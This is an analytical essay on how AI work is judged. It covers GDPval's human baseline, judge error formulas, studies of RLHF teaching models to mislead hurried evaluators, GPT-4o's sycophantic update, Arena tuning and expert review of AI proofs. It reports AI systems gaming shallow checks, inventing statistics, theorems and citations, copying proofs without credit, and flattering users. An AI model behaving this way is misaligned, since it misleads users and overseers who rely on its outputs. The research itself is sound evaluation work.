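Supporters of GDPval can reasonably answer that employers choose between AI and people who also make mistakes, so it would be odd to reject an AI for errors they tolerate from staff. Perfection is also a hard standard to apply fairly, since METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes that their projects had already accepted. GDPval's professionals were probably better than the average employee, so a model that ties with them has done well.

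If the scores capture something employers value, they should also help predict use. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar found that business departments whose kind of work showed larger GDPval gains from GPT-5.6 tended to increase their use of frontier models faster. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. This is weak support, because a correlation of that size in so small a sample could easily be chance. People may also use a model heavily before they discover its mistakes.

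The main objection is that the human deliverables may contain errors that nobody has counted. Each GDPval task went through about five human reviews, but Patwardhan and colleagues describe these mostly as checks that the task was realistic, clear and possible to complete. They report no error rate for the human work. A professional with fourteen years of experience is likely to do well, but may still leave errors in a particular spreadsheet, especially if no supervisor has read it.

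The professional may also be the wrong comparison for some buyers. Many employers can now choose an expert who uses AI, and Zeinali and colleagues found that baseline much harder to beat. GDPval also gives the AI a complete written brief, whereas employees often have to work out what is wanted. When the GDPval researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse.

The ordinary professional seems to be the right baseline, but the conclusion drawn from the comparison seems too hasty. Knowing that AI is as good as a professional is enough for someone who already knows how good professionals are and is content with them. But in a field where human work often goes unchecked, an employer may not know how good it is.

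### The scores in 2026

Scores have risen sharply since the original study. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, lists these shares of wins or ties:

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The human side of the comparison is meant to stay fixed, so a rise from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months is strong evidence that AI models got much better at these tasks, or at least at producing what judges prefer. The score alone doesn't show how often their work was acceptable, because that depends on how often the human work was. In the version of the simple model with ties, if 95% of the human work was acceptable, GPT-5.5's score would mean that 84% of its work was too. If only half of the human work was acceptable, the figure for GPT-5.5 would be 70%, and if a fifth was, it would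 be about 25%. The last case is hard to believe of such experienced people, but the difference between 84% and 70% matters to anyone planning to use the work.

These figures count ties as successes. The public GDPval leaderboard reports outright wins as well, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

OpenAI seems to have stopped leading with the human comparison. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) included results for a variant called GDPval-AA in its table of professional tests, but did not report how often the model won or tied against people. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes.

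GDPval-AA comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses OpenAI's tasks but has an AI judge compare different models' deliverables, then turns the results into ratings like Arena's. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the three were effectively tied.

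Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1,866 means it should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. This ranks new models cheaply and quickly, but the scale includes no human work, so an employer can't tell from a rating whether a model's work would match a professional's. An AI judge may also have its own biases. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but it was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

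### What would settle the dispute

The most direct remedy is to ask experts whether each deliverable is fit to use, as well as which one is better. OpenAI already has a severity scale for this. It could apply the scale to both winning and losing AI work and mix in the human deliverables without labels. To estimate b, experts would need to rate only 220 human deliverables, far fewer than the 1,980 comparisons behind each model's score.

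Other tests already use absolute standards. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a deliverable that satisfies every item on the marking scheme still gets no credit if it contains a material invented fact. A client would probably also weigh such an error heavily. Such a standard can be too strict, so it would help to mark lawyers' own work the same way.

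An audit of the baseline has to be more thorough than the original judging, or it will miss the same mistakes. Auditors could recalculate the spreadsheets and check claims against the reference files. Where they find an error in a human deliverable, they could correct it and run the comparison again. If the AI's win rate barely changed, the flaws in the baseline would not have mattered much.

The judges need testing too. Organisers can do this by slipping in pairs where they already know the answer, such as a sound budget beside a better-looking copy with a wrong total. Suppose that, when only one of two deliverables is acceptable, judges choose it with probability q instead of always. The formula becomes

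win rate = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(a − b)/2

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, perfect judges give the AI a win rate of 27.5%. Judges who are right three times in four give it about 39%. Anyone who assumed those judges were perfect would infer an acceptance rate of about 73% for the AI, when the true rate is 50%. Judges' mistakes pull the result towards a draw, which makes the worse side look better than it is. The planted pairs provide an estimate of q and the audit provides b, so the organisers could solve for a. The answer would be only approximate, because real judges also choose between two acceptable deliverables on other grounds, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

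Rare catastrophic errors would remain difficult to measure. If experts checked 220 deliverables and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, or one in 73. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 deliverables without such an error.

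## Whether training on quick verdicts teaches models to look right

Organisers can correct a win rate for judges' mistakes only if the judges are about equally easy to mislead with each model's work. Training can break that condition. When developers reward a model for answers that hurried judges accept, it may learn to give better answers, but also ones that only look better.

Hurried judges miss more errors when an answer is assertive or well presented, so a reward model trained on their verdicts scores these answers highly. RLHF then makes such answers more likely, even when they are wrong. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model trying to deceive.

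### How a judge's errors can grow

A judge's errors do limited harm if they happen at a constant rate. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, s the chance that a judge accepts a right answer, and f the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one (the false positive rate). Then

share accepted = a × s + (1 − a) × f

and anyone who knows s and f can work back to a:

a = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

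Suppose half of the answers are right, and judges accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. They accept 60% of answers overall, and the formula correctly gives 50% for a. Then suppose training makes the wrong answers more convincing without making any more answers right, and f rises to 50%. Judges now accept 70% of answers. A developer who still assumes that f is 30% will conclude that the model is right 67% of the time, although it is still right only 50% of the time.

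Training can raise f simply by favouring whatever the judge accepted. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and a judge accepts all 50 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If training continued until the model gave only the kinds of answer the judge had accepted, 50 of every 60 answers would be right, raising accuracy from 50% to 83%. But the judge would accept every remaining error, and accepted errors would rise from 10% to 17% of all answers.

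A judge who can't check anything and goes by style might accept 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Training on those verdicts would leave the model right half the time, as before, but the judge would now accept all of its wrong answers. Real training stops well short of this, partly because developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Still, the example shows that when the false positive rate rises, the model's answers may or may not have improved, depending on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones.

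### More convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested the idea by having people judge answers from two small models, one for reading and one for programming, before and after RLHF. Each model had about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from three to five people who worked without a time limit.

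The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model, and the programming model in one.

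| Task and source of the reward | Rise in share accepted | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming, a relative increase of about 60% in each. The paper's summary gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but those figures are percentage points.

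The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same question twice. They put about as much effort into judging the trained model as the original. The readers used their full three minutes for both, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible evaluators.

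The evaluators' comments give some idea of what changed. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. In one programming case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's.

The evaluators had three minutes for the reading task, but most people would need 15 to 20 minutes to read the passage once. Even before RLHF, they accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The experiment therefore tested people who could do little more than look up a few sentences.

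None of the three rewards came from verdicts collected under the evaluators' own time limits. The verdicts on similar answers came from people who had as long as they wanted, and the programming reward did not use human verdicts. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly tried a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The results of this check correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The programming result is therefore evidence about training on shallow checks, whether a person or a computer carries them out.

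Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness, using the reading answer key and the full set of programming tests. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. Because the answer key was a deep verdict, this is some of the best evidence that reward quality mattered. But the test covered only 160 questions per task. The reading model in this version was also not rewarded for arguing well, and its evaluators often said they were unsure.

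### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. They re-ran the reading experiment with the Arena reward model and again saw the reward rise during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

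The training code suggested a reason. It cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, so the model was answering questions about stories it had mostly not seen. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not contain enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so these estimates are probably about right.

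The reward models had even less information, because they were given the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story. They could learn what a good argument sounds like but could not check whether its quotations were real. An appendix table in the original paper lists their inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it. A reader could therefore hardly have noticed the problem.

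In a corrected run, Chandna and colleagues made three changes:

1. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts.
3. They told the model to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to ask for evidence.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. The appendix describes a training curve from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the model learned the answer format. Training with a reward model based on people's preferences had made the model answer correctly more often, the opposite of the original finding.

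The researchers also tested the new model and new instructions together with the story cut again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the missing text mattered, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, in which they attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed, but the researchers did not test them separately.

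Chandna and colleagues count a run as "reward hacking", where the model exploits flaws in the reward, only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. By this definition, the run with cut stories doesn't count. But a model whose reward rises while it keeps guessing could well be learning to sound convincing, the effect Wen and colleagues reported. Only people judging the answers could show whether this happened, and the re-examination had no human judges.

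For the same reason, the corrected run doesn't show that the false positive rate stayed low. About 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how persuasive those answers were. As in the example above, a model can become much more accurate while its remaining mistakes get harder to spot.

The re-examination covered one of the three setups. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, so the team could do only a few. For programming, the team found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might encourage dense code that people find hard to read, but the team writes that it would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

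### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the re-examination that flawed rewards were part of the design, and that they never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still have to accept this. They say they left the story out of one reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

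The last point has some force, since people can read little of a passage in three minutes. But even a hurried person can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Time pressure on judges also doesn't explain why the model being trained saw only a tenth of the story. That left it little chance of being right, so sounding right was almost the only way to earn more reward. The critics seem to be correct in objecting that the original paper presented this setup as standard practice.

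The reading result is still evidence that training can make people worse at judging a model's work when the model usually can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect the right answer. This could happen on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where checking is also hardest. The result is not a good estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, so the figure of 24 percentage points should not be applied to commercial chatbots.

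The programming result is better supported than the reading result. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, the reward was based on running the code, and false positives still rose by 18 points among judges who could also run it. Repeating part of the experiment with full descriptions and longer programs would be more useful than further argument about the reading task.

### The GPT-4o update

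Commercial chatbots provide less controlled evidence. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

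The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

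Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Staff who had spent longer with the model were less happy. Some said it felt "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

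This fits the claim that rewarding quick verdicts trains a model to produce what raters favour at a glance. The A/B test couldn't catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once and published no measurements, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The expert testers' warning was also vague, so it is weaker evidence for deep verdicts than it may seem in hindsight. Wider use exposed the problem within about two days.

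### Users and paid annotators

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. Their doubts are about the more common kind of RLHF, which uses paid annotators and which they consider different in important ways.

Users rate conversations about their own lives, work or opinions. If the chatbot agrees that a quarrel was the other person's fault, the user has a personal reason to press thumbs-up that an annotator reading the same exchange doesn't have. Users also have no instructions and probably won't look anything up, whereas a developer can give annotators guidelines and sources, pay for their time, and check their work against known answers.

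Users also have some advantages over annotators. Like Arena's voters, they know what they meant by the question, and they may later find out whether the advice worked, though feedback given right after the reply won't capture that. Annotators may be tired or paid by the item, and the same polished errors can fool them. So annotators' feedback probably carries less risk of rewarding flattery, but still some risk of rewarding persuasive mistakes.

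### Tuning a model for Arena

The clearest case of a developer aiming at Arena's votes is Meta. Its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, but credited it to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download. Meta said it had optimised this variant for "conversationality". After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena rated the public version, several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AINews reported.

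The gap between the two versions shows that developers can win many more votes by tuning a model to voters' tastes. The published comparisons record only which answers people liked, so they don't establish that the experimental version was less accurate or that its errors were harder to notice.

Developers can exploit noise in the votes even without training on them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested as many as 27 private variants on Arena in a single month before the Llama 4 release, and that selected companies could choose which scores to publish. If 27 equally good variants each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes would shrink that advantage, but they wouldn't shrink an advantage that came from a more popular style.

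Singh and colleagues also ran a training experiment. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena battles, and compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on Arena.

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
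| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data may improve leaderboard scores without improving models in general. But practice with Arena's questions might also have made the model better at answering them, and few people would expect that practice to help with a multiple-choice exam. An AI model judged the comparisons, and nobody checked the winning answers for errors, so the experiment can't show whether the answers improved or only looked better.

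### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' before-and-after test with a leading model from 2026. Work on sycophancy comes closest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophantic behaviour can become stronger after RLHF, but researchers often can't tell whether the reward, the training method or a combination of the two is responsible. It tries to trace the effect from people's comparisons through the reward model to the trained chatbot. It also proposes a correction that stops training from making the model agree more with users' opinions, while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. Because someone must identify the bias before it can be corrected, this approach would not address persuasive factual errors that neither the raters nor the developers had noticed.

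Training on quick verdicts could plausibly teach models to look right, and the GPT-4o update suggests that something like this has happened in a major product. The size of the effect in current training is unknown.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could settle much of this by training two copies of the same model, one on quick verdicts and the other on deep ones. They would collect both kinds of verdict on each pair of answers, train a separate reward model on each kind, and run the same amount of RLHF with both. The models would need to have the full task, as they did in the corrected reading run.

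Experts would then check both models' answers thoroughly, without knowing which model had written them, and new judges would assess the same answers quickly. If the model trained on quick verdicts won more approval from the quick judges but did worse in the thorough check, the claim that such training teaches models to look right would be correct for those tasks. If the two models did equally well in the thorough check and their errors were equally easy to spot, developers could save money by training on quick verdicts.

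The researchers should repeat both checks at several points during training. A gap between quick approval and true quality that widened over time would be the effect that Wen and colleagues describe, whereas a constant gap would be ordinary measurement error, which a developer can correct for. Including some tasks that the model can usually do would test whether persuasion replaces accuracy mainly on tasks it usually can't do.

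Deep verdicts cost more than quick ones, so the comparison would be fairer with a third copy of the model, trained on as many quick verdicts as the budget for deep verdicts could buy. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a few deep verdicts and many quick ones.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%, the test would need quick verdicts on about 385 wrong answers from each model. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, researchers would have to check about 1,500 per model to find that many. Using tasks with reliable answer keys would make this checking much easier, but would exclude the open-ended work where quick verdicts are most common.

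*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) sets out a plan, fixed in advance, for a similar comparison involving training with automatic checkers that sometimes pass wrong answers. Its safeguards prevented anyone from calculating totals for answers verified as wrong until the human author had signed the specification. A study of human verdicts would need a similar rule, because researchers who had seen the results could otherwise choose the definition of a convincing error that suits their view.

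## How reliable careful experts are and what helps them

Experts disagree even when they take their time, which is a problem for an experiment of this kind because it treats a thorough expert check as the truth. GDPval's judges agreed with one another 71% of the time, METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had already merged, and the trained writers who judged fiction agreed only moderately. Some of this disagreement may be real difference of opinion and some may come from individual judges being inconsistent, which a repeat test like the one with chatbot users can reveal.

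### The same expert three weeks later

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University score seven research ideas close to their own work in each of two rounds, typically 23 days apart. Each round had six new ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper by other people. The published idea was the same both times, which the participants didn't know in advance. They rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

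The unchanged idea gained 0.44 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the rise could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, with 57 researchers and 7,182 ratings, reported a gain of 0.61. With 7,938 ratings, the evidence for a general upward drift looks weaker.

The evidence that individual experts are inconsistent is much better. The reliability of the overall score was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that people repeat their scores exactly and 0 means that the scores are all noise. A single score carried a typical error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so the smallest change that can confidently count as a change of mind is

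1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

or nearly half the scale. Ratings of clarity were among the least repeatable.

Averaging ten experts' scores would cut this error to about 0.5 points. As with Arena's votes, averaging would not remove a shift that most of the experts share, and that shift would distort any comparison between scores from different months.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer fits a system to one round of ratings. The AI system had written 100 candidate ideas for each researcher, and an automatic evaluator had picked six for the first round. Zhang's team adjusted the evaluator to match the first-round ratings and had it pick again from the same 100. The new picks scored 0.29 points higher than the first. But after the team subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the new picks scored 0.16 points lower.

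They conclude that the improvement was transient, which seems too strong. The interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes both zero and the original gain, and the correction relies on one noisy pair of scores per person. Still, a gain of 0.3 points between two rounds deserves little trust unless both rounds included some unchanged items, which take little effort to add.

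### When experts agree with each other

Experts who agree with each other can still all be wrong. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, studied qualitative coding, in which researchers label texts so that they can count themes. Three trained people and five LLMs labelled 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI assistant, choosing from 72 labels such as "grading" or "unit planning".

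They measured agreement as the number of labels that two coders both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder picks "grading" and "unit planning" and another picks only "grading", the score is 0.5. The human coders averaged 0.52 with one another but only 0.30 with the LLMs. Most researchers would conclude from this that the LLMs were worse.

An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. The researcher had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person and an LLM, and chose the person's labels in 51.5% of them, which is indistinguishable from an even split. This result depends on which models were included. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labels in 59% of its comparisons with people and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 37%.

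The results varied by label. The human coders agreed fairly well about when a message concerned English language skills, but in disputed cases the verifier endorsed that label 30% of the time when a person had applied it and 61% of the time when an LLM had. The coders seem to have shared too narrow a reading of the label. For "tiered scaffolding" (adapting material to pupils at different levels), the verifier endorsed 86% of the disputed labels applied by people and 27% of those applied by LLMs. These percentages rest on few cases, typically about 18 disputed comparisons per label.

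The study also used only one verifier. The coders had settled borderline cases together over three rounds of discussion, and an outsider might reject a convention that made sense to them. So the study shows that coders can agree with each other and still disagree with an independent expert, but it can't show who was right.

### First Proof

Mathematics gives a firmer test, because enough checking usually shows whether a proof works or has a gap. In the First Proof project, academic mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions the mathematicians have found but not yet published. They released the first ten problems on 5 February 2026 and let anyone try them for about a week. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, AI had produced confident proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own trials, but only two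 were correct. Experts soon questioned outside solutions that had at first looked credible.

When OpenAI posted its solutions on 14 February, its chief scientist said that six were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, lists five. The organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had led the company to believe that its solution to the second problem was incorrect.

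Nobody formally graded this first batch. The organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and could not always tell how much help the AI had received.

For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves and copied the refereeing process of a mathematics journal. In *First Proof Second Batch*, they report that thirty specialists graded 39 solutions, labeled with animal names instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each solution and graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two grades counted as a pass. An editorial board then combined the reports on each solution into one verdict.

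Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The splits among referees that the editors describe were between neighbouring grades. The referees worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. They also did most of the work in two days, whereas a journal may give a referee months.

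A less specialised reader would probably have accepted some of the rejected solutions. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete, but it had quoted a known result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with exceptions whose total probability is zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the hard part of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

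These scores are a poor guide to what AI can prove now. In August, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had each been open for a decade or more. The February episode is more useful as evidence about checking, because experts who had several days to read a proof believed it, and it turned out to be wrong.

### Looking up the sources

First Proof's referees found many faults by comparing solutions with the papers they cited. One geometry solution derived the required result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the AI system had invented one that matched the question. Two solutions to another problem relied on lemmas that the cited sources didn't contain, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them.

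Looking up cited results helps because checking whether a paper states a result is usually easier than working out whether the result is true. But a reader who confuses the two will make new mistakes. In one solution about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence), neither of the two papers cited for the key fact contained it, yet the referees think the fact is probably true. An accurate citation can also pass on an error from the source.

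Checking the listed sources doesn't reveal missing ones. Three AI systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz by adapting his earlier paper, in places line by line and with the same labels, and two of them never cited it. The referees noticed because they knew the paper.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits a verdict into separate questions or defines what each grade means. Some of First Proof's referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers told them to call revisions minor if they would trust another specialist's correction without needing to check it. This test is much easier to apply consistently than the word "minor" alone.

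The instructions also said that a comprehensible and correct solution should get minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. The solutions that borrowed from Schwartz without credit therefore passed, although the editors thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected at least one of them if a human had submitted it. The rule is sensible for testing mathematical ability, but it means that a pass doesn't show a solution is fit to publish, and more careful refereeing could not have changed that.

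Detailed scales don't necessarily make experts more consistent. In the Duke study, none of the eight quality ratings was clearly more repeatable than the overall score. A rubric can also lead several experts to make the same error. Liu and colleagues' coders wrote their label definitions and practised applying them together, which may be how they came to share narrow readings.

### Proof checkers

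A proof checker such as Lean verifies each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The person writing the proof can put "sorry" in place of a missing step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced the August results, and Quartz (2026) reports that they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs that contained no "sorry".

One of the ten concerns a game for two players who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. Under the theorem, if no strategy is sure to win one round, the chance of winning n rounds played at once falls exponentially as n grows. Yuen (2026) had proved a weaker version ten years earlier. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the new proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but he did not yet understand it. The manuscript covered routine set-up at length and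 introduced the crucial step deep in the text without comment, which would normally make him suspicious.

First Proof's referees complained of the same habit of skimming over the hard step, and several of the solutions they rejected failed at that step. This time the step was sound, so a reader judging by style alone would have had good reason to doubt a correct proof.

Lean checks only the formal proof, so mistakes can remain in the text that people read. An audit note posted in August 2026 reported that one of the manuscript's lemmas was printed with a condition reversed. Anyone relying on the printed lemma could be misled, but the theorem stands. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, treats it as proved and reaches a stronger result by a different method. If the players' best chance of winning one round is 1 − ε, the rate of decay in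 OpenAI's bound depends on ε¹³, while Jain's depends on ε³, as does an earlier improvement by Song. For ε = 0.1, ignoring other factors, the guaranteed decay is ten billion times faster with ε³ than with ε¹³.

A proof checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Suppose a theorem concerns every natural number n greater than 0, and someone types "less than 0" by mistake. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so no such n exists, and any claim about every such n is trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, although it proves nothing of interest.

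*LeanMarathon* (2026) calls a valid proof of the wrong theorem the most damaging failure in formalising research, because it wastes all the work that follows. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), which formalises economics papers, errors in stating the theorem are also the most common, such as assuming something that the proof was supposed to establish. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a researcher reviewed seven AI-written formalisations that had counted as successful and found that three did not faithfully state the original theorem, including one that gave only half of a two-way claim. Seven is a very small sample, and the four faithful ones came from the same papers the researchers used to choose their AI model, so the failure rate elsewhere could be quite different.

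People can combine ordinary reading with a proof checker such as Lean. When Claude produced a new result on the Riemann zeta function, two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work to understand it, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. The mathematicians could judge whether the result was the one they cared about, and the Lean check could catch errors in the steps.

### AI critics

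An AI critic points out possible errors, and a person decides whether they are real. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise computer code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

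For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal statements in Lean of the main theorems of 50 papers from the journal, one of the top in mathematics. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each statement in depth. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol audit the files and checked the models' findings by hand.

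The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, all of which had passed expert review. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem is false. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem fails when the number of variables is zero. Journal referees may have missed such cases or thought them too obvious to mention.

The instructions to the AI explain part of the success. They suggested testing special cases and looking for a short proof or disproof of the statement. If a theorem that took experts dozens of pages to prove has a three-line proof in Lean, the Lean statement is probably wrong. Lean can check the short proof, so the team didn't have to rely on the AI's judgment. In most fields, which have no equivalent of Lean, an expert has to investigate each complaint. Browning and colleagues don't report how many false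 alarms they dismissed.

They have found no more mistakes since releasing the statements, and by October outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50. That is some reassurance, because a statement with a valid proof isn't false, though it may still be weaker than the original theorem. Other collections have also contained mistakes, and one repository of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by October.

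AI criticism helped the systems in First Proof less. Three of the four were harnesses. A harness puts a question to one chatbot and has another check the answer, often several times (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, which was also the main model in two of the harnesses.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
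|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

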